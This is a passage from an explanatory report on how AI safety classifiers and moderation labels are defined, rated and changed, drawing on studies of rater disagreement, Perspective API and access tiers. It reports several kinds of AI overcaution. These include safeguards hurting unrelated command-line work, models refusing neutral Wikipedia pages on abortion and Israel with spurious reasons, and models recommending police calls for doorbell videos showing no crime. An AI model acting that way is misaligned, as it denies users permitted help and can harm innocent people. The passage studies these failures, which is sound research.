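The boundary can depend on who is asking as well as on the product. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs. A request to test an attack on a piece of software may therefore trigger a safeguard for one customer and get a full answer for another.

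Checking who the customer is adds evidence about intention, which the wording of a prompt often doesn't reveal. But Anthropic decides which purposes are beneficial, and a student or hobbyist with a harmless interest may have no organization to apply through.

The safeguards sometimes pass a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The earlier Fable 5 did this with some requests when Anthropic launched it in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Those requests involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Distillation looks out of place beside biology because it most directly harms Anthropic's business, though a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards.

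Broad safeguards also affect people whose work has nothing to do with the harm category. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in which Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blogger attributes the difference to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

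### Changes that nobody announced

Users can't object to a change in the rules if they don't know about it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that looks for such changes by repeating the same test every two weeks (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, with 20 more that are heavily censored in China. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page and counted refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation tool every week.

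Refusals of encyclopedia pages were rare overall, ranging from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the models differed widely in which subjects they refused. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics censored in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Violence accounted for 81.5% of what OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, including a page describing the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. OpenAI's 2022 list had explicitly classed neutral depictions of violence in context as acceptable.

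Some results changed within weeks. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation tool did not show this rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. One of the reasons listed in GPT-5's output was "detailed medical instructions or dosages."

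These percentages are based on few pages. Each topic had at most ten, so the jump on Israel involved at most four pages, and GPT-5's change on abortion involved two. Because models can also respond differently to the same page each time, Dai and colleagues ran some of the abortion pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had previously repeated, 75 times. It never refused a comparison page on skilled workers. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the refusals on abortion pages, but the researchers did no similar check for Israel.

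The cause is unknown in both cases. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion pills in the same week, and Gaza was prominent in the news in August, but OpenAI announced no change on either subject. It may have changed a policy, or it may have shifted the boundary by accident while updating the model for another reason. Most of GPT-4.1's refusals also gave the length of the text as the reason, though the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. Someone using the model would have no way to tell whether the change was deliberate.

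### Asking the public

Two companies have tried letting members of the public help write rules for how a chatbot should behave in general, including what it should refuse. Neither experiment covered a separate classifier's list of harm categories.

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. The sample roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. The process produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, kept those with broad support across the two main opinion groups, and reworded them as principles that could guide training.

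About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests and had similar political leanings, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine areas tested, including age, disability and religion.

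The method favors agreement, so it works least well on the most contentious categories. If one opinion group supported a statement and the other opposed it, the statement was left out of the constitution. The researchers also made many of the choices that shaped the outcome, including the opening statements and the level of support required. Claude's actual rules changed very little. With Claude 3, in March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the project on respecting disability rights. It had not promised to adopt the rest.

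For its collective alignment project, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to sensitive prompts and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those implied by its existing Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly agreed, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document.

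OpenAI adopted some of these changes, largely as clarifications, and postponed or rejected others. Participants were more willing than the company to let a model write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined to allow it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also favored allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said it agreed with in principle but needed more research and product work to allow. Both reasons were plausible, and OpenAI published them, which is more than most companies do, but participants had no vote on whether they were good enough.

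## Choosing raters and measuring their disagreement

The participants in those two projects helped write rules. Raters usually only label examples, but their labels become the ground truth, so two companies that hire different raters may build different detectors from the same policy. How much this matters depends on how often people disagree and whether particular kinds of people tend to disagree in the same direction.

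### Who calls a comment toxic

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20. Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings, on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five raters chose the same point on the scale for only 15% of comments. This result overstates ordinary disagreement, because the researchers deliberately included more of the kinds of comments that had divided people in a pilot, and because "slightly" against "moderately" counts as a disagreement. Raters also disagreed about why comments were toxic. When all five found a comment toxic, they ticked the same set of reasons, such as insult, threat or profanity, only 0.4% of the time. This suggests that raters asked to sort posts into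 a long list of harm categories would often disagree.

Some groups flagged more comments than others. After the researchers controlled for other traits, LGBTQ+ raters' odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other raters. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if other raters flag 30% of comments, LGBTQ+ raters would flag about 41%.) The odds for people who had been targets of toxic content were 1.48 times those for people who hadn't. For people who had witnessed it, the figure was 0.78, perhaps because they had got used to it. But the survey asked about these experiences after the rating exercise, so the comments may have influenced the answers.

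Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' beliefs as well as their identities. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, each anti-Black, vulgar or written in African American English, and answered questionnaires on subjects such as free speech and race. Those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts much less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, so these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in raters' average scores. Race accounts for roughly 1%. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

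The results also suggest that people can be strict about some kinds of posts and lenient about others. Conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but rated harmless swearing as more offensive. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive and more racist. A company that hired mostly conservative raters might therefore get a detector that flags Black users' ordinary speech too often and attacks on Black people too rarely.

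Sap and colleagues looked for this in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its scores for anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who held strong racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people low in such beliefs. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot. Both studies covered only the US, and 85% of the raters in the first were white.

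### Chatbots, images and other countries

The *DICES Dataset* (2023) uses a large, varied pool of raters to assess chatbot safety. One part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025) reports that 173 raters from the United States and India judged these conversations, with an average of 72 answers to each question. With that many answers, researchers can compare how different groups rated a single conversation, which is impossible with three or five.

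*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries and had each of them rate 40 texts and fill out a questionnaire about moral values. Half of the texts were chosen at random from items likely to be ambiguous, so this study too sought out disagreement. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites it as evidence that moral values predict safety labels better than broad demographic groups do. But surveying everyone's values is expensive, and the 2026 paper describes demographics as a useful proxy.

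*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset of ratings of generated images. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities. The raters rated 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Agreement among them, corrected for chance, was very low, at 0.24, partly because the researchers had favored images that divided earlier raters.

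The average differences between groups in DIVE were real but small. The probability that a woman would give a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White one, and 0.503 for Gen Z (ages 18 to 27) compared with Gen X (44 and over), a difference that hardly matters in practice.

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) analyzed 5,372 comments that the same raters wrote to explain their scores. Many raters judged the prompt as well as the image, although their instructions were to prioritize the image. Some found badly drawn faces disturbing, or even took them as a sign that the person pictured was in pain. A third of the raters wrote nothing, so the comments overrepresent the more talkative ones.

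Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gender difference arose because many of the images sexualized women. They removed the 350 images that were sexually explicit or concerned gender. The difference stayed almost the same, so something else must account for most of it.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 Americans score the same 150 chatbot prompts, many of them borderline, from 0 to 100. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%. The 2% is a share of all variation, including the difference between harmless and dangerous prompts, so the traits must explain a somewhat larger, but still small, share of the disagreement about any given prompt.

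Some of these results also conflict with the earlier work on comments:

| Trait of the rater | Calling comments toxic (Kumar and colleagues) | Rating prompts as harmful (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| More education | More often | Lower ratings |
| LGBTQ+ | More often | No clear effect |
| Religion very important | More often | No clear effect |
| Woman | No clear difference from men | Higher ratings |
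| Has experienced online toxicity | More often if a target, less often if a witness | Higher ratings |

The findings may conflict because the material differed. Insults on 4chan often target a group, while a question to a chatbot about tools used in self-harm doesn't. Li and colleagues also had far fewer raters, so they could have missed modest effects. Either way, a developer can't look up which groups are "sensitive" and recruit a few raters from each.

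### When a good agreement score hides a split

Suppose ten people, eight from group A and two from group B, rate 100 comments. All ten agree that 30 comments are harmful and 60 are harmless. The other ten comments contain a coded insult against group B, which both raters from group B recognize and none from group A do.

Two raters picked at random will agree 96% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.92, and researchers often treat anything above 0.8 as reliable, so most teams would probably be satisfied. But the A raters miss ten insults among the 40 comments that the B raters consider harmful. A majority vote would put all ten into the training data as harmless.

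Alpha would be the same if those ten comments were merely confusing and a different pair of raters mistakenly called each one harmful. To tell the two situations apart, the team has to record which rater gave each label. It can then divide the agreement within a group by that group's agreement with everyone else, after correcting both for chance. Rastogi and colleagues use this ratio, the group association index. For group B it is 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28. If the mistakes were scattered, it would be close to 1.

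In DIVE, the index was 1.04 for both women and Gen Z, but 1.39 for Black members of Gen Z and 1.30 for Black millennials. A team that compared only men with women, or young with old, would have missed the two higher values. But overall agreement in DIVE was so low that even members of these two groups probably often disagreed with one another, unlike the two B raters, who always agreed.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which developers have used to train more than 200 models, records which of two chatbot answers a crowdworker preferred. In the "harmless" portion, crowdworkers tried to provoke a harmful answer and then identified the more harmful of two. They had no written definition of harm, so they relied on their own ideas of it. Their prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one asking what the chatbot would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

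Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset by labeling about 4,200 of the preferred answers as acceptable, unhelpful or harmful. They judged only about 12% acceptable and 44% harmful. Answers that weren't acceptable had often been preferred because the alternative was worse. To check their own reliability, they compared two sets of labels for 400 conversations. The two sets had similar totals, with 184 and 183 labeled unhelpful, 162 and 170 harmful, and 54 and 60 acceptable. The second set adds up to 413, so it contains an error. But Cohen's kappa was only 0.50, which with totals like these means the labels differed on about three conversations in ten.

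This disagreement was among the auditors, who had written the categories themselves, not among the original crowdworkers. In one conversation, the chatbot declined to support Black Lives Matter, saying it wanted the movement to be less confrontational. One auditor called this harmful and another acceptable. The auditors attributed the low kappa to the small sample and their own demographic characteristics. But a small sample makes kappa less precise without systematically lowering it, and they give no breakdown by background, so the cause is unclear.

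### Mistakes, unclear rules and differing values

Labels alone rarely show why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines HateXplain, a hate speech dataset with three raters per post. It points out that a rater who disagrees with the other two may have a different threshold for hate or may have misread the post, and three raters are too few to tell which.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy. Its examples involving human raters come from a part of DICES in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations.

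| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in doing the task | A rater labels the whole conversation unsafe because of what the user said, when the instructions ask only about the chatbot's answer | Better training and quality checks |
| Unclear policy | The chatbot changes the subject instead of refusing, and the policy doesn't say whether that is enough | Rewriting the policy |
| Differing values | Millennials object more than older raters when a chatbot responds kindly to a flat-earth believer and then changes the subject | Deliberation about whose view should count |

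Asking raters to explain every label would be slow, and people often misreport their own reasons. Oesterling and colleagues instead try to infer each rater's private rules from the labels:

1. A language model lists words and phrases that bear on safety, and the researchers merge similar ones. For one dataset this left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text. The marks are meant to be factual: a text mentions a weapon or it doesn't.
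3. For each rater, the researchers train a small model that predicts the rater's labels from the concepts. One version learns rules such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the chatbot changes the subject". It treats a text as safe unless some rule applies.
4. The researchers compare one rater's rules with another's, or with rules learned from safety experts' labels, and interpret the differences.

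The method finds differences automatically, but a person still decides whether each one comes from a mistake, ambiguity or values. The researchers call it a mistake if a rater's rules depend on the user's behavior when the task is about the chatbot's answer. They call it ambiguity if the rules concern a case that the policy doesn't settle. To identify differences in values, they look for rules that distinguish demographic groups and check that these rules apply to the conversations on which the groups disagreed.

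In a simple test, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe. The inferred rules correctly reflected the difference. On ordinary labels from five language models, the small models predicted 71% to 83% of verdicts correctly. The version that learns explicit rules was much weaker at finding texts the language models had called unsafe, catching 47% to 78% of them. People may well be less consistent than language models and so harder to predict.

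The sources are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying a policy often means making a choice about values. A company that adds "changing the subject is acceptable" to its policy removes an ambiguity, but it also rules against the raters who think a chatbot should challenge a bigot.

Even apparent mistakes may reflect raters' views about what counts as harm. Some raters of DICES conversations ignored their instructions and judged the user's words, and some DIVE raters ignored theirs and judged the prompt along with the image. Since people in two separate studies did much the same thing, they may consider a malicious request part of the harm. Retraining them would make the labels more consistent with the instructions, but it would also remove that view from the data without anyone having argued against it. Oesterling and colleagues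 have not yet tested whether their remedies improve agreement or the resulting detectors.

### Whether a more diverse pool is worth it

The main argument for a diverse pool is that groups reach different verdicts on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated a typical safety evaluation by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, then averaging each set. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that the rest of the pool would probably have passed. That is about 6% of the category's 450 images, a large share for a company trying to find what it has missed.

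Raters trained in safety policy and two automated classifiers also passed many bias images that the diverse pool considered harmful. This doesn't prove that the pool's diversity caused the disagreement, because the researchers had no demographic information about the trained raters, and training may have taught those raters to apply a narrower standard.

When only a few people rate each comment, a group can be left out by chance. Kumar and colleagues used five raters per comment because, in a pilot, the average of five ratings was close to the average of ten for 78% of comments. That is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but it doesn't ensure that each comment is rated by someone from a minority group. About 16% of their raters identified as LGBTQ+, so if raters were assigned at random, about 42% of comments would have had no LGBTQ+ rater.

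The results from *PluriHarms* support skeptics who say that demographics explain very little, but a small average effect can include a large effect on a few items, as with the ten coded insults. How much those items matter depends on what the detector targets. Developers probably need raters from the targeted ethnic groups to build a detector of attacks on those groups, but probably not to build a detector of malware requests.

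Group averages also hide differences between individuals. Nobody can speak for all Black women or all conservatives, and a developer who recruits two of each may treat their personal opinions as the group's. Kumar and colleagues found that setting Perspective's threshold separately for each person improved its accuracy by 86% on average, while setting it for each demographic group improved it by 22%. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores on 100 prompts and had it predict that person's scores on other prompts. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when it learned from the whole pool's average scores.

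This is a strong argument for personal filters where they are possible. But a platform that deletes a post deletes it for everyone, and a station can't set a different alarm for each passenger. Someone still has to decide whose judgments count when one decision applies to everyone.

Developers could recruit by belief instead, since beliefs predicted ratings of anti-Black posts far better than race did. Sap and colleagues note that several hate speech datasets used crowdworkers chosen for their liberal ideology. Developers have good reasons not to let people with racist beliefs define racism, but screening raters this way settles part of the definition through hiring, where outsiders are unlikely to see it. Developers would do better to put that part in the written policy. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset builders at least report their raters' attitudes and demographics.

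Recruiting people who are targets of abuse as raters means paying them to read abuse, which could harm them. Kumar and colleagues warned participants that they might feel targeted or recall bad experiences, left out most of the worst comments, and paid $1 for a task that took a median of 13 minutes. Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for about 37 minutes and hid each image until the rater chose to view it. The warning identifies a risk, but how often raters are harmed is uncertain. Developers can reduce the risk by sending these raters only the items where their judgment is likely to differ from other raters', though someone has to guess which items those are.

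### Camera footage

These studies all used text or still images, and it is unclear whether anyone has run a comparable study on camera footage. The CCTV operator experiment described earlier compared trained people with untrained ones, not people of different backgrounds or beliefs. UCF-Crime and TAU-Bench left out clips whose meaning was unclear, which removes much of the disagreement before anyone can measure it.

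Raters are likely to disagree about video, because Chicago residents' perceptions of street disorder varied with the racial makeup of the neighborhood. A study modeled on DICES could show a hundred people the same clips of someone waiting in a doorway or pacing a platform, and keep every answer. The raters should include police officers, station staff and people the police often stop.

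## Wording the question that raters answer

Anyone who showed such clips to a hundred people would also have to decide what to ask them. For a clip of a man in a doorway, the question could be whether he stays longer than five minutes, whether he looks suspicious, whether he is breaking a rule against loitering, or whether staff should go and speak to him. The same rater might say yes to one of these and no to another. A descriptive label records whether a feature is present, and a normative label records whether someone has broken a rule. Descriptive labels seem more objective, so developers may be tempted to collect those and turn them into verdicts with a formula, such as "if he stays longer than five minutes, he is loitering".

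### Reporting a feature or judging a violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether such a formula gives the verdicts that people would reach themselves. They invented four codes. An item broke a code if it had any one of three features:

| Code | Features that break it |
|---|---|
| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
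| School meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Forum comments | Negative about race, religion, gender or similar traits; threatening; obscene |

The researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments for each code. For every item, 20 people who never saw the code answered yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the dog was large. The researchers worked out the verdict from their answers. Another 20 people read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their verdict. If judging a violation only meant spotting features and applying the rule, both groups should have produced the same verdicts.

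The feature reports implied more violations under all four codes. The share of raters whose answers amounted to "violation" differed between the groups by an average of about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so they include a good deal of chance variation. If a fifth of people would call an item a violation, two random groups of 20 answering the same question would typically differ by about 10 points. When the researchers kept the direction, chance differences mostly canceled out, and the gap was under 8 points for clothing and comments but still 15 to 20 for meals and pets.

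The two groups also differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. A test of this kind can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the result for individual comments is no better than chance, although the average shift across all the comments was clear. The differences were concentrated in borderline cases. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the feature raters disagreed with the majority, 63% got significantly different verdicts from the two groups. The question's wording matters more for a bowl of cereal, which may or may not count as sugary, than for a plate of doughnuts, which clearly does.

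People who read the code may have answered differently because they knew more about the context. "High skin exposure" may mean one thing at the office and another at a party. To test this, the researchers asked a third group about features but told them the purpose, for example that the clothes should be suitable for an office or school. This group's answers still differed significantly from the direct verdicts under every code. For meals and pets, they didn't differ significantly from the answers of the group without context. For comments, adding the context increased the share of items with a significant gap from about 4% to 10%.

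Rater errors could also produce a gap by adding up across questions. If a rater wrongly ticks each of the three features 10% of the time, independently, the formula would flag a harmless item 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). But if this were the main cause, people who judged the three features before giving a verdict should find more violations than people who gave the verdict first. Balagopalan and colleagues tried both orders on part of the data and found no significant difference.

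They suggest instead that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgment. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" only misdescribes it, but saying that it breaks the rules might force somebody out of their home. The idea is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and it doesn't fit every result. The gap was larger for school meals than for clothing and comments, even though judgments of clothing and comments fall on a particular person. Vague features may explain part of the gap, since nobody can tell from a photo how much sugar a meal contains.

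### What a detector learns from each kind of label

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested both against people's direct verdicts on new items. Models trained on feature reports were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 points, while keeping the feature labels and using a bigger model improved it by 2.1 points. But results for comments varied a lot between training runs, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

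The test treats people's direct verdicts as correct, which gives models trained on such verdicts an advantage. Treating them as correct makes sense if a company wants to automate the judgments its moderators already make. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that juries usually return a verdict without first listing the facts they have found. But a school that bans sugary meals may want the ban enforced literally, in which case raters who let a borderline pudding through made a mistake. Feature labels would also let the school recompute its verdicts if it dropped its rule on fried food, whereas raters would have to rejudge any meal labeled only "violation."

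The experiment has other limits. All 3,373 raters were crowdworkers in the United States or Canada, and the codes were invented, so the verdicts affected no one. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, and avoided features that depend on a person's intentions. A detector of "suspicious" behavior has to deal with intentions, and a guard who must confront the person on the screen may give the benefit of the doubt more or less often than a crowdworker does. Developers can cheaply check how the wording affects their own labels by asking some raters each question about the same clips. At a minimum, Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to publish the question they used, and to warn customers if they trained a model on feature labels.

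### Raters' own views or a fixed policy

A developer also has to choose whose standard the rater should apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish between asking raters for their own views and asking them to apply a policy somebody else has written. Facebook's first moderators relied on their own views, removing whatever made them feel bad, until the company gave them a policy to apply by telling them to look for specific, recognizable things.

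Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 British crowdworkers. The first group had to say whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second had to say whether a post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines and an instruction to disregard their own feelings. The third got the same question as the second but only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

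Agreement was far higher in the group with the guidelines, where Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.78, compared with 0.20 for personal views and 0.15 for the short definition. Earlier raters had split two to one on each of these tweets, so 0.78 is impressive, and ordinary posts would probably have produced more agreement in the other two groups. The short definition didn't help at all, which suggests that raters may not apply a one-line definition of a harm category consistently. The guidelines may not explain the whole difference, though, because the third group's prompt, as printed in the paper, doesn't tell raters to set their feelings aside.

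Which approach is better depends on what the labels are for. Labels that record raters' own views work like an opinion survey, so they require many raters. They can show which posts divide people, how a particular group sees them, and whether users would accept a moderation decision. Taking a majority vote discards the differences that the survey was meant to measure.

Fixed-policy labels suit a platform that needs thousands of similar decisions. When two raters disagree, either one has misapplied the policy or the policy is unclear, and the company can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the policy and object to it. The drawback is that somebody has to write guidelines for cases nobody has seen yet, train the raters, and give them time to look things up. Raters will still fall back on their own views where the guidelines have gaps.

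Röttger and colleagues' main complaint is that many datasets neither measure what people believe nor follow one policy. For example, one hate speech dataset gave raters 11 criteria, but these included whether a tweet "uses a problematic hashtag", which left raters to rely on personal opinion. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset has a similar problem, because developers have trained models on its crowdworkers' personal ideas of harm as if they were a single standard.

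Röttger and colleagues call own-view labels "descriptive" because they describe what raters believe, while Balagopalan and colleagues use the word for reports of features. They argue that both of Röttger's questions are descriptive in this second sense, because "is this hate speech?" asks what a post is, not whether it breaks a platform's rules. The distinction seems small when the rater has pages of criteria to apply, but the experiment on meals and dogs suggests that raters might be more lenient if the question mentioned a violation.

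### Perspective API's definition of toxicity

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective API, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, so a lot could depend on how it defined a toxic comment. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines one as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Raters using this definition have to judge a comment's manners and predict how other people will react to it.

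The raters saw a different definition from the public one. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, report that the instructions covered rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that a comment must meet both conditions under the public definition but only one under the raters' version. If a regular on a football forum swears cheerfully at the other regulars and nobody minds, the comment is rude but drives no one away. It isn't toxic under the public definition, but a rater following the instructions should mark it as toxic. A newspaper that had read only the public definition might reasonably not expect the software to flag it.

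Jigsaw's method also mixed raters' own views with a fixed policy. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation around it. They were given eight examples and first had to pass a test on comments with "correct" answers, as they would under a fixed policy. But words like "rude" left most of the judgment to them, and Jigsaw combined their answers into one label.

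Some evidence also counts against the idea that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Jigsaw had relied on a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. These findings can both be true, since toxic comments may stop some readers from posting and keep others scrolling. If so, raters need to know which readers the question is about before they can answer it.

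Perspective gives each comment a score from 0 to 1. According to Rieder and Skop, the score estimates how likely a reader is to see the comment as toxic, not how severe it is, so a mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a set of comments, half of which were toxic. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that set, the same score would mean about an 11% chance on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic. Researchers have still often treated 0.7 as the line between toxic and harmless.

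Jigsaw also built models from normative labels. The New York Times shared 16 million comments that its moderators had handled since 2007, and one of the models predicts whether the newspaper would reject a comment. These labels came from actual moderation decisions under the newspaper's rules, which is roughly what Balagopalan and colleagues recommend. But they reflect one newspaper's standards, and according to Rieder and Skop, other news sites used the model to promote high-quality discussion. A former community editor at the Times recalled that moderators had rejected most of these comments under a single tag, "inflammatory", and would have used more specific tags if they had known that a model would be trained on them.

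Jigsaw is closing Perspective. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and cites lower demand for a standalone tool now that AI has improved. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February and isn't helping users switch directly to anything else. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and nobody will be able to rerun the measurements in them. This was already difficult because Jigsaw didn't always announce when it retrained the model. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million pieces of text for future comparison.

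### Asking models about doorbell videos

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and the wording of the question can change a model's answers too. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) used 928 videos that owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had shared publicly in 2019, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Each video showed one person. Human annotators had marked about 39% of the videos as showing an actual or attempted theft or break-in, and the rest as showing people who knocked, waited, left or talked to the resident.

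The researchers gave up to ten frames from each video to three models that were among the best at the time, and told them that the camera had recorded an unfamiliar person near someone's home. They asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?" They repeated each question three times per video, for 2,784 answers:

| Model | Question | Yes | No | Ambiguous | Refused |
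|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Crime? | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4 | Police? | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Crime? | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 | Police? | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Crime? | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Police? | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini's answers never stated that a crime was happening, but they recommended calling the police 46% of the time. In one case, GPT-4 described a man at a door as simply checking some papers, then recommended calling the police because he was "suspiciously lingering". The annotators thought he was waiting for someone to answer. In videos without an annotated crime, Claude recommended calling the police 43% of the time, Gemini 38.5%, and GPT-4 11.9% when it didn't refuse.

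People in the experiment on meals and dogs became more lenient when they had to pass judgment, whereas these models became more severe. The two studies aren't quite parallel, though, because "crime" is itself a legal conclusion, so Jain and colleagues' factual question already contains some judgment. Someone could also see no crime and still consistently want the police to check, particularly if the person has just tried the car doors. Gemini's zero mostly reflects hedging, since about 90% of its answers to the crime question were ambiguous. The researchers didn't ask people the two questions, but they doubt that residents would call the police nearly as often when nothing criminal had happened.

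Even so, the factors that led the models to recommend calling the police are hard to defend. With other factors held constant, Claude was about 26 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for a vehicle break-in than for someone waiting at the door. All three models were much more likely to recommend it at night.

In a simple comparison of videos that showed a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white neighborhoods (64.7%) than elsewhere (51.8%), and Claude did the same by a smaller margin. For videos without a crime, no model showed a significant difference. But when the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and other features of the area, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighborhoods with a larger share of white residents. For Gemini, the probability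 was about 16 percentage points lower in an all-white neighborhood than in one with no white residents.

The second result suggests bias against minority neighborhoods, but it deserves some caution. The models never received the location, so they must have reacted to something in the picture that varies with it, such as the style of the houses. The factors the researchers studied explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the answers, and GPT-4's result is based on the 257 videos for which it didn't always refuse to answer. The models weren't more likely to recommend calling the police when a video showed darker-skinned people. Jain and colleagues suspect that developers had tested for bias by skin tone but hadn't thought to test for bias by neighborhood.

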